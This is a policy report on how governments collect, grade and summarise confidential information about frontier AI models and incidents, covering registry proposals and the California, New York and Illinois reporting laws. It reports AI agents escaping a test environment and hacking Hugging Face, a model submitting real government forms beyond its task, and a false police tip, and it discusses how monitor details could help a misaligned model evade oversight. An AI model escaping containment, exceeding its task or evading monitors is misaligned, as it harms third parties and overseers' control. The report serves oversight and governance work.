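# Confidential government records on AI systems and the public totals drawn from them

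## Why governments hold AI information that they do not publish

Governments have begun to collect technical details of the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, called frontier models, and reports of what has gone wrong with them. They publish only part of what they receive. Laws in California and New York define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a frontier developer as a company that trains one.

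Few companies work at or near that scale. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. The leader changes often. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely used capability index in November 2026. Two months earlier, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models on the same index were closed, meaning that their developers sell access to the trained model but do not release it. The next four had open weights, which anyone can download. But a download does not reveal how the developer made the model, and none of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with a full recipe for the training data.

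An outsider can question a released model and measure its answers, but cannot see its system specifications: the architecture, the data and computing power used in training, the results of internal tests, and the safeguards. Outsiders also cannot see models that are still in the laboratory, and some of the strangest incidents of 2026 involved such models. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted a real US government form on a live State Department website. The model had been told to fill in a practice copy, and it looked for the real form when the copy failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) puts the total at 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them, and only Anthropic had the logs that could explain why a model had sent them.

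Officials want information from AI developers, but for the most part they still depend on developers to volunteer it. No federal law generally requires an AI company to disclose dangerous behaviour that it discovers in a model (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Duties arise if the behaviour leads to a data breach, a loss that matters to investors or some other harm that existing law covers. The federal government has started to build a more regular system. After the visa episode, a White House task force said that developers must report incidents at once, and three federal agencies published voluntary guidance with channels for reporting incidents and near-misses.

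A confidential record is information that an agency holds on an AI system or incident and shows only to authorised people. A public summary is what the agency publishes from those records, with names removed and cases added together. An agency can't keep a record confidential just by promising to, because public-records laws, such as the US Freedom of Information Act, give anyone the right to request government documents. To refuse a request, the agency needs an exemption, which is a ground for refusal provided by the law.

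### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental versions of OpenAI's models got out of the company's test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

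A complete report of this incident by OpenAI would describe how the agents left the test environment, which flaws they exploited at Hugging Face, how OpenAI had configured and trained them, and what its staff noticed and when. Other developers could use the report to find the same hole in their own test environments, and Hugging Face's peers could repair the same flaws in their systems. But attackers could exploit those flaws wherever they had not yet been repaired, and rivals would learn something about how OpenAI builds agents. Lawyers could also use the dates as evidence of what OpenAI knew and when.

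A company's public statements can be used against it in court. OpenAI has said that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. California's complaint against the company cites that statement as proof of "alarming gaps" in its safety and monitoring. But withholding information also carried a legal risk for OpenAI. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reports that the attorney general had subpoenaed the company before the suit. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations.

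### Reasons to withhold and reasons to publish

People who defend keeping government AI records secret tend to treat several arguments as one. The arguments should be considered separately because they support withholding different parts of a record for different lengths of time.

The most obvious reason for secrecy is security, since a description of a working attack helps anyone who wants to repeat it. This reason usually weakens with time, because describing a flaw is much less dangerous once the affected firms have repaired it. A general technique for escaping test environments may stay useful for longer.

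A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes steps to protect. Developers treat much of their system specifications as trade secrets. Google explained why in unusual detail to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a yearly scoring of what AI developers disclose. Google said that a figure for training compute may be harmless alone, but that a competitor or an attacker who also has the parameter count, the architecture and a summary of the data could work out a good deal about how it builds its models. If Google is right, an official cannot judge how sensitive a fact is without knowing what else is public.

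Governments also keep incident reports confidential to encourage candour. A useful report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to the people trying to prevent a repeat. A company that expects its report to turn up in court has a reason to write a vaguer one, even if nothing in it is technically sensitive.

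Privacy is a reason to withhold logs that contain users' conversations or the names of bystanders. An Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and the full file on such an incident could easily identify private people. National security concerns overlap with ordinary security concerns but also cover what a model can do. PYMNTS reported that in November OpenAI restricted its cybersecurity model to vetted users. Detailed test results for such a model would show a hostile intelligence service which attacks can now be automated.

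One argument for publishing AI information is that it lets outsiders hold developers accountable. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported on a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including of the danger of losing control of a model, and the group said it had not done so for its latest models. Whether or not the group is right about the law, it could make the complaint only because the commitment was public and anyone could look for the missing documents. If OpenAI had owed the assessments to an agency in confidence, outsiders would not have known whether it submitted them.

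Published reports can also help show which controls fail repeatedly and which safeguards catch the failures, which is hard to tell from a single unusual event. Researchers need this evidence to design tests, and insurers need it to price risk. Legislators need it too. The US Congress has debated stronger controls since July, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and the same incident exposed a gap in a California law that had been in effect for less than a year.

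Many of these aims are compatible. Developers can learn from a technical report that is shared only with them, and a legislature can do a great deal with counts and categories but has little use for an exploit's code. Redaction can therefore resolve much of the conflict between publishing information and protecting security, trade secrets and privacy. It does much less to resolve the conflict between accountability and candour. After an accident, the public most wants to know what the company knew and when, which is also what the company is most afraid to write down. An agency could remove every technical detail from a report and still leave that information in it.

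### From submission to outside check

Arrangements differ by country, but most follow a version of the same six steps in sequence, each of which can fail in a different way.

1. Submission. The developer sends the agency its system specifications or a report of an incident. The incident may fall outside the legal definition: California said that the Hugging Face hack did not meet the reporting threshold of its AI safety law, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Or the developer may not know that there is anything to report. Anthropic's model sent the false police tip in July, the company detected it in late September, and the police heard of it in early October.

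2. Grading. Officials sort the contents by how much harm their release would do. The easy mistake is to give everything the highest grade, since nobody blames an official for a document that stays shut. The opposite mistake is to clear facts one at a time without noticing what they reveal together, which was Google's worry.

3. Restricted storage. The agency keeps the record where only authorised people can reach it. A thief who gets into one developer's files learns that developer's weaknesses. A thief who gets into the agency's files may learn everyone's.

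4. Limited sharing. Some records have to travel, to another agency or to a firm with the same flaw. The usual rule is need to know: a person sees a record only if a specific task requires it. Officials can apply the rule so strictly that a warning never reaches the engineers who could act on it. They can also be too free with onward transfer, the passing of a record to another body. If a safety office hands a frank report to a prosecutor, the next report will be less frank. Some laws try to prevent this with a use limit, which bars the government from using submitted information for certain purposes, such as penalising the company that sent it.

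5. Public summary. The agency publishes totals and general findings. With so few developers this is harder than it sounds. A total of one serious intrusion in July 2026 would have named OpenAI to anyone who read the news. A summary vague enough to avoid that problem may be no use to anyone.

6. Outside check. An auditor, court, legislative committee or independent researcher tests whether the summary is faithful to the records. Without this step a reader has no means of telling an accurate total from a flattering one, and an agency that has received few reports looks the same as an agency that oversees a safe industry.

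The failures accumulate. No care at the fifth step can restore an incident that was lost at the first.

### What developers publish already

How much these closed records add depends on how much developers already tell the public. The best measure of that is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues drew up 100 indicators, each covering one thing a company could disclose about its main model, and awarded a point for each sufficient disclosure. Two team members independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores.

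The thirteen companies averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. The developers most relevant to this report scored much lower: Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. Average scores by topic show what the companies disclose least.

| Topic | Average share of indicators satisfied |
|---|---|
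| Properties of the training data | 15% |
| Usage data | 25% |
| Computing used in development | 26% |
| Impact of the model in use | 29% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Monitoring after release | 43% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Release process | 69% |

Companies are fairly open about the rules for using their products and how they release them, but they say little about what went into the models or what effects the models have had. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each satisfied at most 3 of the 34 indicators on the resources used to build a model. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing their final training run used, which California and New York use to define a frontier model. Twelve of the thirteen companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four assessed risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues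 suggest this difference is commercial, because good capability results help sell a product while risk results may invite lawsuits.

IBM's score only partly supports the claim that secrecy is simply a choice. IBM put the cost of its model at about $10 million, a small sum in this industry, and a company has less to lose by describing a small model than a leading one. Wan and colleagues note that developers are most opaque about computing use for the models thought to have used the most. Disclosures about preventing model theft are a better argument against blanket secrecy. Eight of the thirteen companies described the measures they take to stop thieves from copying their models, though one would expect none to do so. The eight included Google and Anthropic, which had both cited security as a reason for silence elsewhere. So some facts about security can be published with little harm.

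The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because the method changed. The team replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and made others stricter. It also had to compile six of the thirteen reports itself from public sources, because only 30% of the companies it approached submitted one, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But some companies also disclosed less, which no change of method can explain. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training corpus as 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process). In 2025 neither company disclosed the same information about its newer model.

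Those scores describe models from the first half of 2025. Partnership on AI's later *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 organisations and more than 150 documents, is somewhat more encouraging about usage, finding that the public has more information than ever on what people do with AI. On incidents, it found moderate progress among the leading companies and limited progress among the rest, and the public still does not know how common serious incidents are. It also found that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly provide for information to be shared confidentially. If that continues, the first reliable count of serious AI incidents will probably come from confidential government records.

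## What a confidential AI record contains and how its parts are graded

The idea that governments should keep confidential files on AI models dates from July 2023, when *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a simple register. Developers of the largest models would have to describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, but would keep the models and data files themselves. In 2024, the US Commerce Department's NTIA suggested federal registries of high-risk AI uses, incidents and audits. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield co-wrote, gives the most detailed version of the idea.

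### The 2024 registry proposal

Under this plan, a developer would register a model before releasing it to the public and confirm or correct the entry twice a year. A model would qualify if its training used at least 10^26 computing operations or 10^14 tokens, or if it had at least 10^12 active parameters (numbers adjusted during training). A lower threshold of 10^23 operations would apply to models that specialise in dangerous fields such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

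The entry would include the developer's legal identity, how much of the model anyone can download, the parameter count and the training compute to within 10%, and the number of training tokens to within 5%. The developer would also outline the architecture and describe the model's purposes, security measures and monitoring after release. It would submit the results of any tests it had already run. McKernon and colleagues did not want the registry to require new tests, because they thought the science of testing was too immature to support a standard.

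McKernon and colleagues modelled their AI registry on older ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) registers drugs and medical devices, and the EU's REACH system registers chemicals that a company makes or imports in quantities above one tonne a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a registry of products that contain nuclear material, and the Federal Select Agent Program registers organisations that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins. Some of these bodies already publish only part of what they hold. The FDA discloses which drugs it has approved but keeps proprietary trial data confidential. Under REACH, the public can see how a chemical is classified and labelled, but not its full composition or how the company makes it. Inspectors check what select-agent laboratories declare, whereas McKernon and colleagues leave audits of AI developers to possible later laws.

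To protect the registry's contents, the proposal would give access only to approved officials. The public could check only whether a developer had registered a particular model. Business customers would need this check because they would face fines for using an unregistered model that required registration.

McKernon and colleagues would also keep some sensitive facts out of the registry altogether, including detailed hardware information such as the location of data centres, which could help saboteurs. They cite the theft of 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, disclosed in 2015, as a warning. Developers would not at first have to name the sources of their training data, although the plan's own summary lists provenance among the fields. McKernon and colleagues also note that a private registry would attract less public scrutiny and less resistance from AI companies.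 That would make the registry easier to set up, but it is no reason to keep any particular field confidential.

Several laws contain parts of this plan, whether or not their drafters drew on it. President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and report security measures and adversarial test results for the most dangerous ones. A later administration rescinded the order. California and New York use the same threshold and require large developers to provide quarterly summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The EU has a documentation form for general-purpose models and a longer Model Report for the riskiest. China goes furthest on enforcement. Deployment without a registration number is illegal there, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026). In February,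 Hadfield still found it striking that the United States had no registration regime specific to AI (*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, 2026). New York's disclosure statement for large developers probably comes closest to one.

### Who could misuse each part, and for how long

McKernon and colleagues would keep nearly the whole file confidential. An agency that graded each field separately could disclose more of it, because the fields differ in who could misuse them and how long the danger lasts.

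Most information about identity and ownership is already public through company registers. The exceptions are client lists, detailed finances and the names of staff with access to the model. A foreign intelligence service could bribe or threaten those staff for at least as long as they have access.

Rivals are most interested in a model's architecture and size. Disclosing that a model is a transformer, the standard design for language models, does no harm, but disclosing a new design could save a competitor months of work. The harm lessens once others have found or published the same idea, though a laboratory several years behind would still gain from it.

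A field of this sort can also be partly open. The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's Code of Practice gives some readers more precise figures than others. The European Commission's AI Office can ask for the parameter count to two significant figures, while national regulators and companies that build products on the model get only a range, the highest being everything above one trillion. For training compute, the AI Office again gets two significant figures, national regulators get the order of magnitude, and the companies get nothing.

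A rival could use a compute figure to estimate what a model cost and how fast its developer is scaling up, but the figure soon becomes outdated. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given performance halves every eight or nine months, so a two-year-old figure is a poor guide to what the same result would cost now. Much of the sensitivity of training data sources is legal. Developers fear that copyright holders will sue them, and that risk can last longer than the model's commercial life. The better reason to give these sources a high grade is that a rival could copy a carefully chosen mix of them. Fear of lawsuits is a weak reason, because an author who sues over a copied book is not misusing information.

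Test results vary widely in sensitivity. Developers advertise their scores on general benchmarks, but a detailed account of how a model helped testers plan a chemical attack would show a malicious user what to ask for. That account stays dangerous for as long as people can use the model, which is indefinitely if the model has open weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safeguard details by how risky they are to disclose. Developers can usually describe how they train a model to behave well without exposing a weakness. The exact workings of a monitor or filter are riskier to describe, because an attacker, or a misaligned model that came across the description, could use them to get around it. The danger lasts until the developer replaces the safeguard,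 and longer if other developers use the same one.

Publishing a developer's security arrangements would mainly help thieves and saboteurs. A company can change its passwords in an afternoon and its network in a few months, but a data centre stays in place for decades. An agency could publish the general security standard a developer meets and keep the data centre's layout confidential for as long as the building is in use.

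An incident narrative may describe a flaw that is fixed within weeks, include a customer's name that stays private permanently, and state what an engineer knew on a certain day, which a plaintiff could use years later. Officials therefore cannot sensibly give the whole narrative one grade.

### Models that only the developer uses

Developers would register models before public release, so the registry would have missed some of the models that matter most, including the experimental ones that broke into Hugging Face. McKernon and colleagues knew that a model could do harm during testing, but thought that earlier registration would burden developers and make entries less reliable.

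Charnock and colleagues address this gap for models that do sensitive work inside the company that made them, such as writing training code, generating training data or testing other models. Some of these models may also be available to the public. The paper's table of suggested disclosures has four categories.

| Category | Examples of what the developer would disclose | Main risk of disclosure |
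|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relation to released models; scores on tests of AI research ability; share of internal computing that goes to these models | Rivals learn about strategy and coming releases, and may speed up in response |
| Usage | Types of task; how long models work without human steering; share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | Rivals learn working methods; heavy reliance on unsupervised models attracts criticism |
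| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other controls; how staff have tried to defeat them; results of misalignment tests | Attackers or misaligned models learn how to evade the controls |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; which behaviours staff watch for and how they respond | Weak practices become visible, or staff stop looking for problems they would have to report |

For most of these entries, Charnock and colleagues recommend a high-level public summary, redacted where necessary, and a detailed report for regulators or trusted evaluators. The public might learn that a company uses a model to generate training data, while regulators would also learn at which stage and with how much supervision. Some facts in the detailed report would later become public. For example, a developer could tell regulators immediately which family an internal model belongs to, and tell the public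 after a short delay.

Under the proposal, developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. A company that can't manage the full table would start with four items: the behaviours it watches for and its planned responses, how far its internal models outperform its public ones in relevant areas, its safeguards, and the share of training changes that human experts review. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wants federal law to give the government a view of internal models too, and of the growing automation of AI research.

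Charnock and colleagues accept that splitting a report into two versions does little to help a company with poor practices, since the regulator still sees those practices. They also let developers decide, for now, what goes into each version. This is a weakness, because a company can easily call an embarrassing fact sensitive.

Developers' own promises are even looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy for a model that poses a serious and unmitigated risk to the public. The company "aims" to share relevant information with governments, which "may" include the model's characteristics, evaluation results and mitigation plans. The reviewers gave the policy half marks for information sharing because its wording was vague.

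### Collecting less in the first place

Data minimisation means collecting no more than a particular task requires. An agency doesn't have to grade or guard information it never collected, and cannot leak it. The EU's rules for general-purpose models partly follow this principle. Under the Code of Practice's *Transparency Chapter*, the developer fills in the documentation and keeps it. The AI Office can request items from it only when they are strictly necessary for its work at the time, and must state the legal basis and purpose of the request. Developers keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market, so the evidence should still exist if an official requests it later.

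The principle is easiest to test on the three most dangerous things an agency might hold.

Model weights are the trained model itself, and anyone who steals them can run it without the developer's controls. Officials don't need a copy to answer most questions. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) notes that inputs and outputs may be enough to find out whether a system discriminates unlawfully. One organisation told NTIA that to find out what a thief could do with a stolen model, evaluators need the same access as the thief, including to the architecture and parameters. But evaluators can have that access at the developer's site, without the agency taking a copy.

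A working exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. The company that has to repair the flaw needs the exploit, or at least enough detail to reproduce the problem. An agency can warn others by giving the product's name and version and a description of the flaw.

Exact prompts are harder to do without. In the visa-form episode, whether the model disobeyed, misunderstood or did roughly as it was told may depend on the exact wording of Anthropic's instructions. A developer could paraphrase such instructions in its own favour without anyone noticing. But the full logs may contain passwords and strangers' personal details. The agency could reasonably take a summary, require the developer to preserve the originals, and have the right to read them where they are held.

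The objection to thin records is that they cannot support verification, because an official who holds only a description has nothing to check it against. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* gives the example of the UK's register of algorithms in central government. Registration is formally mandatory, but no outside party verifies the entries and there is no formal penalty for failing to register.

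The 2024 registry plan has the same problem with its most important number, training compute. This is roughly the hardware's peak speed multiplied by the training time and by the fraction of that peak the training run achieved. A cluster with a peak of 5 × 10^19 operations a second, running for 90 days at 40% of its peak, performs about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. McKernon and colleagues want the reported total to be within 10% of an independent assessment, but they would require only the cluster's speed, not the training time or the fraction achieved. An official could not tell whether the true total was 1.6 × 10^26 or half that, which would be below the legal threshold. The EU form is better because the AI Office can ask for the training time in both days and chip-days. But those entries need only one significant figure, so the check would catch only large misstatements.

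Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check them. They think the temptation is weak, because companies must publish safety frameworks that others can later compare with events. This argument is less reassuring for confidential reports, because few people will ever be able to make that comparison.

Longer reports would not fix the problem of thin records, because they can be wrong too. Someone has to inspect the systems. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment. Inspectors can therefore find problems that developers have missed, and this does not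 require a government database of weights and exploits. But as far as Charnock and colleagues report, developers agreed to these inspections. If an agency has no right to demand access, or never uses that right, the objection to thin records still holds.

### An invented incident, field by field

Made-up cases are easier to grade than real ones, because facts about real cases are often missing. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident of May 2026, and has not said whether it notified the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

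Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased coding agent in an environment with no internet connection except a gateway for downloading approved software. The gateway is a commercial product that two other AI developers also use. On 3 March the agent finds a flaw in the gateway that lets it reach any address. It gets into a small parts supplier's server and copies about 1,200 customer records. The developer's staff notice on 5 March and report it. California's four-field form would record only an outline of this. A fuller record might look like this.

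| Field | Entry | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Name and contact | Restricted | Attackers would learn where the flaw is still open, and the next report might be vaguer |
| Date | 3 March | Restricted | Readers could match the day with news reports; the year is enough for the public |
| Type of event | Agent left its test environment and entered another company's system | Public | A broad category does not help anyone repeat the attack |
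| Model | Unreleased agent, related to a product due in June | Restricted until release | Rivals would learn the developer's plans |
| Parameters and training compute | None | Not collected | They do not explain the escape |
| Faulty component | Name and version of the gateway, with a description of the flaw | Restricted, later public | Attackers could use it against every customer who has not installed a repair |
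| Attack code | None | Not collected | The gateway's maker needs it; the agency does not |
| Instructions to the agent | One-paragraph summary | Restricted | Officials must judge whether the agent exceeded its task, but the task may reveal the developer's plans |
| Full prompts and logs | None; the developer preserves them for inspection | Not collected | They contain passwords and customers' details |
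| Failed safeguard | The monitor checked the agent's commands but not its network traffic | Restricted | The same monitor still watches other models |
| Time to discovery | Two days | Public | It is embarrassing, but of no use to an attacker |
| Harm | About 1,200 customer records copied | Public | The number identifies no one; the supplier's name stays out |

The developer would probably object most to publishing the time to discovery. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns evaluators who work inside AI companies, discusses a useful rule for this. A developer could ask evaluators to remove security details, legally privileged material, commercial secrets and other people's confidential information, but could not have a finding removed just because it was unfavourable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed similar limits. The exception for "commercially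 sensitive" material is the weakest part of the rule, since almost any bad news about a company fits that description. An agency would do better to ask whether a rival could use the fact to build something, which it could not do with a discovery time of two days.

The grade of the faulty component changes over time. On 5 March the agency tells only the gateway's maker and the two other developers that use it about the fault. The maker issues a repair on 19 March. It is still too early to publish the field, because attackers can study the repair to find the flaw, and customers who haven't installed it remain exposed. By 30 April every known customer has installed the repair. The agency then regrades the field as public, and engineers elsewhere can look for the same mistake in their own gateways.

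Before the agency names the gateway product, an official has to check who is known to use it. If the developer in this case were the only AI company known to use it, naming the product would identify the developer. The agency would then have to publish the type of flaw without naming the product.

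## State incident reporting in California, New York and Illinois

California was the first US state to require AI developers to report dangerous incidents to the government. New York and Illinois have since copied most of its law, including its definition of an incident, and their versions take effect on 1 January 2027. All three states keep the incident reports confidential and require an agency to produce an annual summary with anonymised totals.

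### Origins of the California law

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill by state senator Scott Wiener. According to Pho, it would have required developers to assess whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year, and keep a means of shutting their models down. OpenAI opposed the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

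Newsom also commissioned a group of researchers to work out principles for a law. Their study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), described its approach as "trust but verify". According to Loring's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, the group recommended adverse event reporting, which means collecting accounts of harm after a product is in use. In September 2025 Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, whose opening findings cite the group's work. SB 53 requires incident reports, but not the audits or the shutdown mechanism.

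*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, examines how California should put SB 53 into practice. It explains that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies are then supposed to verify what the companies claim. The office that receives incident reports must review them, but its ability to verify them is limited because SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a developer's systems.

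### From the incident form to the annual report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) put the Governor's Office of Emergency Services in charge of reports. Since January 2026, a frontier developer has had to tell this office about any critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The reporting form must ask for four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
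- a "short and plain statement" of what happened
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The law does not require the form to include questions about which safeguard failed, how much harm resulted or how long the developer took to notice. The office could add such questions, because the law sets only the form's minimum contents. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to.

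If the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. That authority could be the police, so the most urgent warnings may go to someone other than the office that compiles the totals. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the developer must also file the ordinary report.

Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal that developers use, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes as confidential. The office must review every report from a developer, but it can choose whether to review one from the public. The annual report covers only incidents that the office has reviewed, so the published figures leave out any public reports it doesn't review.

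Large frontier developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

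The office must restrict reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know. The Act does not apply the same rule to incidents involving a model already on sale, even though those reports could describe a flaw that anyone with an account could exploit. An incident report that mentions internal use is presumably restricted in the same way, which would give the form's fourth question a practical purpose.

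SB 53 exempts the incident reports, the internal-use summaries and the warnings that employees send under its whistleblower provisions from the California Public Records Act. The exemption covers each report as a whole and has no end date. In the invented gateway case, an agency could safely disclose the faulty component eight weeks after the incident, but SB 53 would let the office withhold it permanently.

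California's constitution requires legislators to justify a limit of this kind. The Legislature said in its finding that publishing these reports might endanger the public or hinder the people dealing with an incident. That reason supports temporary secrecy much better than permanent secrecy. Trade secrets and the need for candour would be better arguments for permanent secrecy, but the finding does not mention them.

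The law allows officials to pass incident reports to other public bodies. For everyone else, the only product is the annual report due from 1 January 2027, which will contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents reviewed since the last one. The office must leave out anything that would compromise:

- a frontier developer's trade secrets
- a frontier developer's cybersecurity
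- public safety
- the national security of the United States.

It must also leave out anything that another state or federal law prohibits it from including.

The first report has not appeared. The state's register of agency reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the due date as 1 January 2027 and shows no filing. The Act requires the office to send the report to the Legislature and the Governor. It does not separately require the office to publish the report, although the register has a column for a web link.

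The annual report need not cover the internal-use summaries. These should arrive four times a year from every large developer, which makes them the most regular source of information in the system, but the public may never see even a count of them. The attorney general must produce a separate annual report on employees' warnings, also starting in January 2027. That report could be more informative than the incident totals because an employee can report a serious danger before anyone has been hurt.

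Two other features of the Act could make the totals too low. A large developer that fails to report an incident risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million, but the penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, which have the same duty to report. The office may also let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead of the state's. That standard need not require them to notify California, so the state's count could fall while the number of incidents rose.

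### Redactions in published documents

SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and to publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law.

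In California, a developer that redacts a document must describe and justify the redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) and the Illinois act contain the same rule.

Suppose a company's framework includes a paragraph on the monitor that watches the company's internal agents. The company could cut the paragraph and state that it had removed a description of monitoring methods because an attacker could use the description to evade the monitor. Readers would know that the monitor exists and roughly what was removed. They could also object if the company gave the same reason for removing the name of the executive in charge.

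The company decides what is necessary and does not have to send the full text to anyone. The five-year rule mostly helps a later investigation, since the evidence should still exist if the attorney general demands it.

The Office of Emergency Services must omit sensitive information from the state's annual report but, unlike the companies, need not describe what it omitted or why. A reader of a very short report would not know whether there had been few incidents or many omissions. The office could solve this with little effort by voluntarily following the companies' rule.

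### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) assigns incident reporting to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) sets out the same four questions as California's form but allows only 72 hours to answer them. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore cannot postpone the deadline by prolonging its investigation, as California's word "discovering" might allow.

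New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, under New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The statement lists the company's names and offices, its main owners and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the ownership of the model or any other material fact changes. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, but not their contacts.

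This is a register of companies, and the statute does not require them to file specifications of their systems. The office can ask for further information, so it could move the register some way towards the model registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue that makes a developer "large".

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers report to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, so an enforcement official sees every report from the start.

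| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline for imminent death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
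| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or a schedule the agency accepts |
| Company disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| First annual report due | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

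The annual reports in New York and Illinois must omit the same information as California's. But they must also include recommended changes to the law and any information that the agency considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. Officials could use this last requirement to discuss a serious event that was not legally reportable, or to publish general findings from the internal-use summaries. In New York, a developer that follows a federal standard instead of the state's must still send the state a copy of each incident report. California and Illinois do not require this.

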